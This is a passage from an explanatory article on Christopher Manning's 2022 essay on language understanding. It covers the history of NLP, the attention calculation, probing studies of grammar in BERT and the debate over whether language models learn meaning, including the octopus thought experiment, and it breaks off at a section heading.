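# Christopher Manning's 2022 Essay "Human Language Understanding &amp; Reasoning"

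## What is the essay, and what history does it tell?

Christopher Manning's *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022) is an essay about natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse, translate and produce human language. Manning tells the field's history from 1950, explains how the language models of about 2020 work, argues that such models learn meanings to some degree, and ends with a forecast. The essay appeared in the Spring 2022 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which was devoted to AI and society (volume 151, number 2, pages 127–138).

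Manning is a professor of linguistics and of computer science at Stanford University. According to the Stanford NLP Group's page *Christopher Manning*, he led work on statistical language processing before turning to neural networks in 2010. The Queenslander reported in *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026) that the government of South Australia chose him in October 2026 as one of three commissioners for its royal commission on AI.

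James Manyika, the issue's guest editor, told Struntz (2022) in *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"* that he wanted to bring together scientists, humanists and public officials. Other contributors write about law, wages, war and art, and Manning writes for the same general readers, with no equations in the running text. Specialists use the essay too. Stanford University lists it as the only suggested reading for the history lecture that opened its NLP course on 6 January 2026.

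Manning was writing this 2022 essay in the middle of 2021, when GPT-3 was the most capable language model he had to discuss. To show how good machine translation has become, he runs two sentences from "today's" *Le Monde* through Google Translate, and his endnote dates that article to 16 June 2021. The latest work he cites is from August 2021. The issue came out six months before ChatGPT, as Manyika (2026) recalls in *Introductory Notes*, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

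### The chimpanzee argument

Manning begins by observing that scientists who think about artificial intelligence mostly picture the task as recreating one human brain. But one human may not be much cleverer than one chimpanzee or bonobo. These apes use tools and plan, and their short-term memory is better than ours. On this view, humans stand apart because language lets groups of people "network human brains together".

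Manning bases his argument on dates. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated perhaps six million years ago, most estimates make language only a few hundred thousand years old, and writing is little more than five thousand years old. Manning argues that humans came to dominate other animals soon after they could talk, and that writing took them from the Bronze Age to smartphones in a few thousand years by letting knowledge cross distance and time. This evidence is suggestive but loose, because many other things could have changed in six million years, Manning concedes that the origin of language may stay uncertain forever, and the rapid progress to smartphones fits writing better than speech.

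In April 2026 Manning used the chimpanzee comparison again, this time to argue against Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. He was speaking on *Moonlake*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast about a company he helps lead, which builds interactive virtual worlds. By Manning's account, LeCun regards language as a low-bandwidth channel between people, far inferior to vision. Manning replied that chimpanzees have excellent vision and memory but still fall massively behind humans in what they can understand, plan and build. His emphasis had changed since 2022, when he valued language mainly for connecting brains to each other. He now borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "cognitive tool" and stressed that language makes long chains of abstract and causal reasoning possible within an individual mind.

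The portrait of LeCun seems mostly fair. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in *Dædalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that he was not particularly interested in language processing and put video first because he believed a system that could handle video could handle everything. He had not expected learning by prediction to succeed mainly in text. He told an audience on 1 April that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

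LeCun and Manning agree on more than the exchange suggests, since both think a machine should reason over abstractions and ignore most of the pixels. LeCun wants the machine to discover those abstractions itself, while Manning thinks people have already built a very good set in language and mathematics, and that using it could enormously reduce the data needed. His comparison with chimpanzees is evidence that good eyes and an ape's brain are not enough for human achievement. But it cannot show how much language can achieve alone, because every human who achieved anything also had a body and senses. Manning also has a commercial stake in this debate, because Moonlake's technology relies on symbolic representations.

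### Four eras

If language matters this much, it makes sense that language processing developed alongside artificial intelligence. The first famous demonstration of machine translation took place in 1954, two years before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". Manning divides what followed into four eras.

**1950–1969.** The field began with translation, as researchers hoped computers could repeat their wartime success at breaking codes. Manning's lecture slides, *History of Natural Language Processing*, quote the American science funder Warren Weaver, who proposed in 1947 to treat a Russian article as English written in a strange code. Within weeks, the mathematician Norbert Wiener objected that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for this to work.

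The 1954 demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University shows how simple early machine translation was. The system had a vocabulary of 250 Russian words and six rules of grammar, as Hutchins (2004) reports in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. Operators loaded the rules from punch cards. Because two words may need to swap places in translation, each of the 250 carried a code for this inversion (Hutchins 1994). The machine looked up the words, followed the codes and printed the English. The press was enthusiastic, and one headline that Hutchins collected read "Robot translates nimbly".

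Manning attributes the disappointment that followed to two causes: almost nothing was yet known about the structure of language, and computers were tiny. Looking words up in a dictionary and applying a few rules for word endings and word order did not lead to successful translation. In 1966, a committee advising the US government gave a discouraging assessment of machine translation in the ALPAC report. Manning mentions the report in the slides but not in the essay.

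**1970–1992.** Researchers now built programs by hand that handled much narrower subjects in much more depth. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU carried out typed commands in a simulated world of toy blocks, and Bill Woods's LUNAR answered questions about rock samples from the Moon. Businesses used a few systems of this kind to let people query databases in ordinary English.

A standard method was to turn a sentence into logic. Manning works through "The red apple is on the table". A dictionary gives each word a small piece of a formula. "Apple" contributes a property, apple(x). "Red" takes any property and adds a condition to it, which yields apple(x) ∧ red(x), the property of being an apple and red. "The" picks out the one thing that has the property. "On" is a relation waiting for two things. A grammar then dictates the order in which the pieces combine, and out comes

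on(ι(λx(apple(x) ∧ red(x))), ι(λy. table(y)))

where ι means "the one thing such that" and λ marks the variable that a property is about. A program can check a formula like this against a list of facts.

However, someone has to supply the facts. Peter Norvig's 1986 doctoral thesis, another of Manning's examples, discusses a story about a boy named Chang, who lives with his mother and sets off with a net to catch fish "which they could sell". To understand this, a program must work out that the net is a fishing net, that "which" means the fish and that "they" means Chang and his mother. A child does this without noticing, but Norvig's program needed a hand-written knowledge base before it could draw any such inference. Manyika describes the same problem in the expert systems of the 1980s. Extracting rules from experts was slow and expensive, and the resulting systems failed on unusual cases.

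**1993–2012**

As a student in the mid-1980s, Manning had already decided that computers should learn from language data, he says in Stanford University's *The linguist who lay the foundation for generative AI*. The data then arrived, at first on 10.5-inch tapes that computer centres shipped to customers, containing a couple of million words of news stories or parliamentary proceedings.

Early systems used such text by counting things in it. For example, a spelling checker might have to correct "acress" in "a stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour attracts", where the writer could have meant "actress" or "across". In Manning's figures, the chance that "actress" follows "versatile" is 0.0019, and the chance that "whose" follows "actress" is 0.0043. For "across", the two numbers are 0.000092 and 0.000026. Multiplying each pair makes "actress" about 3,400 times more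 likely, so the program gets the right answer without any information about theatre or spelling rules.

Counting soon reaches its limits, however. Early attempts to learn grammar from raw text mostly failed, so the field turned to supervised learning. People labelled text by hand, marking the grammatical structure of thousands of sentences or every name of a person or company, and a program learned to label new text the same way. This worked well for narrow jobs, but it meant lowering the field's ambitions, and each new job needed new human labels. Another weakness was that programs could treat words as bare symbols, with nothing to show that "laptop" is closer in meaning to "tablet" than to "Tuesday".

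**From 2013 onward**, researchers used neural networks, first to tackle the problem of bare symbols. A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. In the earliest version, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, the unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Networks of these units can't be trained in the usual way because the jump from 0 to 1 has no slope. Later units respond more gradually, so they can be trained by back-propagation, in which a computer uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error.

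Such a network represents each word as a word vector, a list of several hundred or a thousand numbers that gives the word's position in a space with that many dimensions. Training sets these numbers based on the contexts in which the word appears. "Laptops" and "tablets" both appear near "devices", "web browser" and "download", so their vectors end up close together, and what a model learns about one word partly carries over to the other.

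The gains were large. On one standard speech recognition test in Manning's slides, the share of wrong words fell from 27.4% to 18.5% in 2012 and to 8.0% by 2017. People in language processing were still slow to be convinced, and Manning's Stanford colleague Percy Liang remembers "fierce resistance" in the early 2010s.

Up to 2018, these networks still learned from human labels, one task at a time. Researchers then began using self-supervised learning on a very large scale. The computer hides a word in a text, or stops before the next one, and the model guesses it. Since the text already contains the answer, no human has to label anything, and the model can repeat the exercise billions of times. Pretraining means doing this on a huge, general collection of text before anyone has settled on a particular use for the model.

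There are two ways to use a pretrained model for a specific task, fine-tuning and prompting. Suppose the task is to sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a modest set of reviews that people have already sorted, which changes the model's weights. In prompting, the user describes the task in the input, perhaps with a few sorted reviews as examples, and adds the new review, all without changing the weights. Fine-tuning was the usual method from 2018 to 2020, with models such as Google's BERT. Manning writes that researchers were surprised by how well prompting worked with the largest models, above all GPT-3.

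### Where the lines fall

Manning writes that self-supervised learning may, in hindsight, turn out to be the fundamental change, in which case the era that began in 1993 should run to 2017. Where it ends depends on whether eras are defined by the kind of machine or by what the machine learns from. Neural networks took over in 2013, but those trained on labelled sentences were still doing the same job as earlier systems, only better. If the source of learning defines an era, the break therefore comes in 2018. This second reading looks stronger, because pretraining is what let one model do many jobs.

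In his slides of January 2026, Manning divides the history differently. Stanford University's *Introduction and Word Vectors* (2026) notes that he gave the lecture as a guest in a course he had created. The first era now starts in 1940, early enough to include McCulloch and Pitts and Weaver's letter. He splits the last era into "Neural NLP" (2013–2021) and "Large Language Models" (2022 to the present), and adds reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to its title. The new line at 2022 matches neither of the essay's candidates, and it puts BERT and GPT-3 in the same period as the labelled-data networks of 2013. Manning opens the newest period with a chart of how many large American companies talk about AI on their earnings calls, with the launch of ChatGPT marked on it. The 2022 date marks when the technology gained wide public attention, but it is a weak date for a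 change in method.

Manning's eras describe what most people in the field were doing, but they are a poor guide to where the ideas came from. In his short history of AI, written with science rather than language in mind, Manyika describes two rival approaches dating from the 1950s, one based on symbols and rules and the other on networks that learn. Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a learning network in 1951 that simulated a rat in a maze, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron followed in 1957. Rule-based programs then overshadowed this work until John Hopfield, Geoffrey Hinton and others revived it in the 1980s. By 1989 LeCun had a network reading handwritten zip codes. Manning's essay covers all of this only in a passing remark about the simple networks of earlier decades.

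Word prediction has an even longer history, most of which the essay skips but the slides cover. Andrey Markov studied the sequence of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913, and Claude Shannon generated text from word statistics in 1948. By 1975, in the middle of the hand-built era, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM was using what it called a language model to predict the next word for speech recognition. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built the first neural language model in 2000, using 32 million words and punctuation marks. In 2007 another team used two trillion words and punctuation marks, but its model could only count sequences of up to five of them. Manning remarks that hardly anyone at the time saw this work as a path to artificial intelligence. He thinks the early attempts lacked computing power, a flexible enough model or enough data.

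## What do language models learn by predicting words?

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a flexible neural network for translation whose design BERT, GPT-3 and nearly all later large language models share. Earlier networks for text mostly worked through a sentence one word at a time, so information from the first word had to pass through every step in between to affect the twentieth. A transformer uses attention, which lets any position in a text draw on any other in a single step.

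### The attention calculation

To interpret "was" in the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", a model needs information from "chef", six words earlier. The network starts with one vector per word and adds numbers that mark the word's position, because attention alone doesn't account for order. It then multiplies each word's vector by three grids of learned weights to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. One word's query and another word's key determine how much the first word draws on the second, and the second word's value is the information passed to the first.

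For the word "was", the calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply the query of "was" by the key of each word in the sentence, number by number, and add up the products. This gives one score per word.
2. Divide each score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors.
3. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The function that does this, softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total.
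4. Take the average of all the value vectors, using these weights.

In practice a computer does this for every word at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Suppose there are three words, with raw scores of 16, 8 and 0. In the 2017 design d is 64, so step 2 divides the scores by 8, giving 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the single numbers 10, 4 and 0, their weighted average would be about 7.6, mostly from the first word. Real values are vectors, and the same averaging applies to each number in them. The division matters because long vectors tend to produce large scores. Without it, softmax would often give almost all the weight to one word, and its slope would then be so close to zero that the network would barely learn.

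Manning mistakenly describes this calculation as comparing the query with the "value" at every position, whereas Vaswani and colleagues compare it with the key. His version gives the key no role, although he has just introduced it. It also obscures a useful feature of the design, that the numbers used to find a word can differ from the information the word then supplies.

A transformer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. The 2017 network's encoder, the part that reads the input, had six layers with eight heads each. After attention, a small ordinary neural network processes each position separately, and the next layer starts from the results. A vector that began as a representation of "was" can therefore come to reflect the verb's subject and, in later layers, much of the sentence.

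### A universal exercise

Nothing in this arithmetic refers to grammar or facts. Manning explains how models acquire both by pointing to the exercise that sets the weights. He admits that guessing a hidden word looks like "a kind of humorless Mad Libs", the party game of filling in blanks. But he calls the task universal, because every kind of knowledge about language and the world helps a model do it better. Three blanks illustrate the idea:

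- "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table." The answer is "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. This takes grammar.
- "The soup was cold, the waiter was rude, and we had a thoroughly ___ evening." Grammar allows "delightful" as well as "miserable". Choosing between them takes a sense of what the words connote.
- "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 in ___." Grammar and tone can't favour Kentucky over Ohio, so the model needs the fact.

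Manning's detailed description fits BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a blank to predict the missing word. GPT models predict the next word from only the earlier ones, a task he mentions elsewhere in the essay. To exclude later words, the network sets their attention scores to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of zero. In "The ___ to the cabinet are on the table", BERT can use "are" to infer that the missing noun is plural, but a GPT model can't. The argument for universality applies to both kinds of training.

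Training rewards a model for any knowledge that improves its guesses, but a simple shortcut may earn much of the same reward. Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives an example where a shortcut fails. The sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food". A model that relied on neighbouring words might predict that the chef will try another shop, while one that connected "was" with "chef" would predict that the chef will stock up and return to the restaurant. Researchers have to test models and look inside them to find out which kind training produces.

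### Looking for grammar inside BERT

The essay's evidence comes from *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (Manning, Clark and colleagues, 2020), which brings together two lines of work from 2019, one on attention heads and one on word vectors. The scores below are for BERT, a small, old model by the standards of 2026, so they don't describe current models. They still matter because Manning based his argument on them.

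In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined all 144 attention heads in the smaller version of BERT. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention from a head as that head's prediction. They compared these predictions with the grammatical links that linguists had marked in *Wall Street Journal* articles. Their baseline was the best fixed rule, such as "always pick the next word".

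| Grammatical link | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All links, using one head | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads had clearly specialised, although nobody had given BERT any grammatical labels. But no head did well on grammar as a whole, and for nouns that modify nouns the best head was no better than a fixed rule. When Clark and colleagues trained a small model to combine all the heads with information about the words themselves, it found the right link for 77% of words. Another head linked phrases to the earlier phrases they referred to and was right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the main word of each phrase.

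The other line of work is the structural probe. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from a network's vectors. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether BERT's vectors contain whole parse trees. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the chef sentence, "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is further away even though it is right next to "was" in the sentence.

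The hypothesis is geometric: some simple transformation of the vectors should make distances in space match distances in the tree. If h_i and h_j are the vectors of two words, and B is a grid of numbers that transforms them, the squared distance after the transformation is

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j))

The transformation is linear, which means it can rotate, stretch or flatten the space but can't bend it. Hewitt and Manning took sentences with hand-drawn trees and adjusted B to make the gap between the two kinds of distance as small as possible:

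min over B of Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_{i,j} |d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)²|

Here d_T is the distance in the tree and n_s is the number of words in sentence s. BERT's weights stayed fixed. For each new sentence, Hewitt and Manning connected the words using the set of links with the shortest total length, then compared the result with the human-annotated tree.

On the larger version of BERT, this recovered 82.5% of the links, compared with 48.9% for linking each word to its neighbour. The best baseline, which passed simple word vectors through a network layer with random weights, scored 59.8%. A second probe read a word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector, and correctly identified the top word in about 90% of sentences. BERT's vectors had 1,024 dimensions, but a transformed space of 64 or 128 dimensions was enough to capture the tree information.

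### Did the probe find grammar or supply it?

Unlike BERT, the probe was trained on parse trees, so a powerful enough probe could learn the grammar itself and use BERT's vectors merely to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe could do well only by memorising the labels. A popular kind of probe, itself a small neural network, scored 97.3% at naming parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. Its high score on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about the vectors it was given, which came from an earlier model called ELMo. A linear probe scored almost the same on parts of speech, 97.2%, but only 71.2% on the random labels.

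This only partly supports Hewitt and Manning's choice of a linear probe, because linear probes also memorise a lot, and Hewitt and Liang did not run their check on the structural probe. The random-weight baseline is a better defence. If the probe could learn to parse from any set of word vectors, it should have done well on that baseline too.

A more damaging criticism is that the probe may use meaning to guess the grammar. Anyone who knows the words "dog", "bone" and "chewed" can guess how they relate without parsing a sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on normal English and tested them on sentences where they had replaced many of the words with invented ones, in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The invented words kept the right endings, so the parse trees stayed the same.

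Every model did worse. Under the structural probe, BERT's lead over a simple baseline shrank by 53%, and GPT-2 fell below the baselines. Scores under a second type of probe fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, although BERT still beat its best baseline by 20.4 points. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that such scores should not count as evidence about grammar until researchers separate grammar from meaning. They leave open whether the models lack grammar, because the weakness may lie in the probes. Their conclusion seems right, and it weakens the essay's main citation. But some knowledge of grammar is the obvious explanation for BERT's remaining 20-point lead.

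Invented words also have a drawback, since the models had never seen them. McGee, Zhang and Blank (2026), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, avoided it by rearranging real words. They compared "The artist by the window painted a landscape" with "The window by the artist painted a landscape", which has the same grammar but is implausible because a window can't paint. In BERT, the heads that specialised in a grammatical link gave it significantly less attention in the implausible sentences for four of six types of link. The results for GPT-2 and Llama 2, a model from 2023, mostly pointed the same way. Even the most grammatical-looking parts of these models mix grammar with meaning. This is a reason to doubt that the models have a separate grammar module. It is much weaker evidence that they have no grammar, since human readers, as McGee and colleagues point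 out, also mix the two.

### The position in 2026

Probes are no longer the main support for Manning's claim. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) rely on controlled comparisons to argue that models learn non-trivial grammar. For example, an experimenter gives a model "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". GPT-2 favours the correct verb in nearly all such cases. People who have to produce the verb in similar sentences get it right 85% of the time. Futrell and Mahowald also warn that models could use shortcuts, because a program that only counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of one standard grammar test.

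*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), a reply to 25 commentaries, partly answers the worry about probes with evidence from causal interventions. In these experiments, researchers alter a model's internal vectors and check whether its output changes accordingly. An intervention can show that the model uses information that a probe can only show to be present. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models sometimes parse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. They also think linguistic theory still offers the best description of human grammar. Their claim is close to the essay's claim that models represent "much of" the structure of human languages.

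Researchers still disagree about what we can infer about people from this success. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argue that humans are born able to learn only certain kinds of language. An "impossible language" breaks the patterns that all known human languages share, for example by using a rule that depends on counting words. If a model learns such a language as easily as English, its success with English is no evidence about why children can learn English.

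Kallini et al. (2024) tested this by training small GPT-2 models on English and on scrambled or reversed versions of it. The models learned real English faster and better. Later results have been mixed, as *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) recounts. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the comparison to many languages and found that ease of learning did not distinguish real languages from impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also found no stable boundary between the two, and its models often preferred the impossible version of a language. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models are less sensitive to grammatical structure and can learn altered languages as long as the meaning is preserved.

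*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) draws the strong conclusion in its title from such results, and adds that models need many orders of magnitude more text than a child hears. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) objects that a randomly shuffled language has no structure at all, so a model's trouble with it proves nothing. *Informational Antilocality* offers a plausible middle reading, in which the hardest languages are those that disrupt the statistical ties between nearby words. Models may learn best when related words are close together. That would be a real bias that suits human languages, but a much looser one than Chomsky's tradition has in mind.

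The critics seem to have the stronger case on the narrow question, because nobody has yet shown that current models reliably tell possible languages from impossible ones. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) treats this as a research programme, in which linguists would keep adjusting the design of models until the models made the distinction better. But the dispute does little to weaken Manning's 2022 claim, because a learner that can master both English and backwards English has still mastered English. The results do count against a hope in his 2020 paper, which criticised training on hand-labelled sentences for giving no insight into how children learn structure. Self-supervised models remove the labels, but they may learn too many things too easily to explain how children learn.

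### Three chosen examples

After discussing grammar, Manning turns to applications of what the models learn. His three main demonstrations are translating text, answering questions about a phone review and summarizing a chest X-ray report. He gives one example of each and no error rates, so they illustrate what the systems of 2021 could do but not how often they succeeded.

The translation comes from Google Translate, which had recently replaced its separate systems for pairs of languages with one large network trained on all its languages together. Manning calls the translation excellent, which is nearly right. In the French, the singer Charles Trenet had formed "un duo à succès", a successful double act, with a pianist. The English has him "creating a successful duet", which sounds like a piece of music.

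In the X-ray example, the computer's summary is similar to the radiologist's, as Manning says. But apart from a line about tubes, the computer copied its phrases from the detailed findings, including "retrocardiac airspace disease, slightly increased on most recent film". The radiologist wrote "left basilar airspace disease", a description of the location that doesn't appear in the findings. The program selected the important points well, but the example doesn't show that it could restate them as the radiologist did.

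In the phone review example, which tests reading, a system called UnifiedQA correctly answers four questions about price, zoom and screen size. Every answer is stated in the passage or follows from it directly. Manning adds that such systems are fairly good at noticing when a passage contains no answer, but none of his questions tests that.

The review also does not test whether a model remembers facts from training, which is a separate claim in the essay. Manning's source for that claim is the 2020 paper on grammar, so he offers little support beyond examples. He writes that models trained on encyclopedias will learn where Lincoln was born and who sang lead in Destiny's Child. Both facts appear in many texts, so a model could know them and still fail on facts that appeared only once or twice in its training text.

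## Do language models understand what words mean?

After describing how well the systems of 2021 perform, Manning asks whether they understand what they are doing or are just elaborate rewriting systems, "bereft of meaning". A model could complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 in" with "Kentucky" without understanding what a birth is. Whether they understand depends on what meaning is, and he begins with two existing theories.

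In denotational semantics, an expression means the things or situations it refers to in the world, or a mathematical representation of them. The logical formula for "The red apple is on the table" comes from this tradition. Manning calls this the dominant approach to meaning in linguistics, the philosophy of language, and programming languages. In distributional semantics, the meaning of a word is a description of the contexts in which it appears. Word vectors are based on this idea. A computer can derive such a description from text alone, but the description doesn't connect the word "laptop" to an actual laptop.

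Some critics say that distributional semantics isn't a theory of meaning. Manning disagrees, though he doesn't simply adopt the distributional theory either. He suggests that meaning arises from understanding the network of connections between a linguistic form (a word as people write or say it) and other things, whether objects in the world or other linguistic forms. He writes that meaning "is not all or nothing". The denser someone's network is, the better their sense of the meaning.

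### Four people and a shehnai

Manning uses the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has a reasonable idea of what the word means, and hearing one would make that idea richer. Someone who has never seen, felt or heard one, but whose friend has explained that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, can already connect the word to India, reeds and playing music. If the friend added that it has holes a bit like a recorder's, multiple reeds and a flared end, each detail would add a connection.

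Manning also considers a reader who knows the word "shehnai" only from two sentences in a novel by Anuradha Roy. In them, shehnai players sit on bamboo platforms at the entrance to a house, and a man who dislikes the instrument's wail puts up with it because the groom's family might expect it. Manning thinks this reader understands the word rather less in some ways. But the reader has learned that the shehnai is played at weddings, which someone who has only held the instrument might not know.

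These meanings don't fit on a single scale, because one person's knowledge of a shehnai need not include another's. Hearing one adds to what a person learned by holding it, but someone who had only heard one wouldn't know its weight. The friend's explanation gives its likeness to an oboe, and the novel gives its social role. A language model trained on text also has only words to go on, though vastly more of them than the people who learned from the friend or the novel. On Manning's account, it could know less than a musician about how a shehnai sounds and more about where people play it.

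### What "no doubt" rests on

Manning writes that, using this definition, "there can be no doubt that pretrained language models learn meanings". The models clearly learn dense connections between words, and the definition counts such connections as enough for some meaning. But because the certainty comes from the definition, anyone who rejects the definition can reject the conclusion without disputing any experiments.

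Another problem with Manning's definition is that it makes meaning depend on *understanding* connections, and sceptics doubt that models understand anything. A printed thesaurus contains a huge network of connections between words, but nobody thinks it understands them. Manning therefore needs either to accept that a thesaurus has meanings or to explain what a model does that a thesaurus doesn't. The obvious answer, which seems a good one, is that a model uses its connections to interpret new sentences, but the essay doesn't spell this out.

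Manning also qualifies his "no doubt" claim, adding that the models' word meanings and knowledge of the world are "often very incomplete" and need to be supplemented with sensory data and other knowledge.

### The octopus

The critics Manning has in mind are Bender and Koller (2020). Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to get across by using it. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. Listeners can do this because they share a language with the speaker. That language gives each expression a standing meaning, which listeners combine with their guesses about the situation and the speaker's state of mind. Both the intents and the standing meanings connect language to something outside language. Training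 text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn the relation.

They illustrate this with a story. A and B, two English speakers, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

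O handles small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that in reply to similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O can't help, and A would discover the deception if the bear didn't eat her first.

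In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never shown what any program does when it runs. They say their point is that asking this model to run a program would be absurd, because code alone doesn't contain the necessary information. They concede that real collections of code include tests that state which output each input should give, but they count these as partial grounding, meaning a connection to something beyond the form.

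The argument combines two claims. The first, that O couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, seems right. The second, that O must eventually give itself away in conversation, looks much weaker now. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but a current chatbot gives sensible advice. O had overheard only two islanders, while a chatbot has learned from text by large numbers of people who know about bears. Bender and Koller anticipated this objection. They argue that the amount of text is irrelevant because people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies, but this assumes that O can only memorise. Still, chatbots are an imperfect counterexample, since their developers also train them on people's judgments of their answers, which provide more than bare text.

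Bender and Koller also accept that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", a useful but incomplete reflection of it. Manning calls the models' meanings very incomplete. The two sides' views of what BERT-like models have learned are closer than their slogans, and much of the dispute is about whether an incomplete reflection of meaning should be called meaning.

### Meaning without coconuts

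Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus story assumes, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice" without an object to point at, and they understand "perpetual motion machine" even though no such machine could exist. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to objects, because a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. It is a stamp because someone pays for it so that a letter will reach its destination. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, its relations to other concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

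On this view, O lacks some of the meaning of "coconut", such as how one looks, but still means something by the word, just as people did with "water" before they knew it was H₂O. This is close to Manning's view of meaning as a network that grows richer as connections accumulate. Piantadosi and Hill also partly address what Manning leaves open by locating meaning in how a system's internal states relate to one another, whatever its training data were. They argue that a system can learn such relations from text because human concepts produced the text, just as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produced them.

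Part of the reply doesn't work against Bender and Koller's argument. They define meaning by communicative intent and explicitly allow intents about bank accounts or imaginary worlds, so words like "justice" are no problem for them. The Moon analogy is a more serious challenge because it suggests that a learner could infer from expressions the thoughts behind them. Experiments would then be needed to find out whether a particular model has done so.

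Bender and Manning argued in person on 12 July 2022 in Seattle, on a panel about the place of linguistics in a field that neural networks had taken over. NAACL (2022), the North American branch of the main professional association for computational linguistics, organised the panel. Arora (2022), in *NAACL 2022*, remembers a "somewhat terse back-and-forth" between them. Weil (2023) gives a fuller account in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of Bender in *New York Magazine*. Bender said that children learn language through relationships with their caregivers, while Manning said children's learning is self-supervised, like a language model's. Bender described conversation as people working together to agree on what someone has communicated. Manning accepted that faces and head tilts carry information, but called what they add "marginal".

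The evidence on children favours Bender. Bender and Koller cite Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television but didn't learn German. They also cite toddlers who learned a new word from someone paying attention to the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen. However, a machine may be able to learn in ways that children can't.

GPT-4 didn't change Bender's mind. Eight months after its release, she repeated the octopus argument in a lecture, *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023), and added another. She asks whether you could learn Thai if you had unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, but someone had removed every book containing pictures or any language other than Thai. Bender says the only strategies that work bring in outside information, for example by recognising the translation of a book you already know. The example is persuasive about people,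 but Piantadosi and Hill warn against trusting intuition here. They point to a mathematical result that a record of one changing quantity can sometimes reveal the shape of a whole system with many dimensions, though this shows only that it is possible to recover a surprising amount from limited data.

### Borrowed reference

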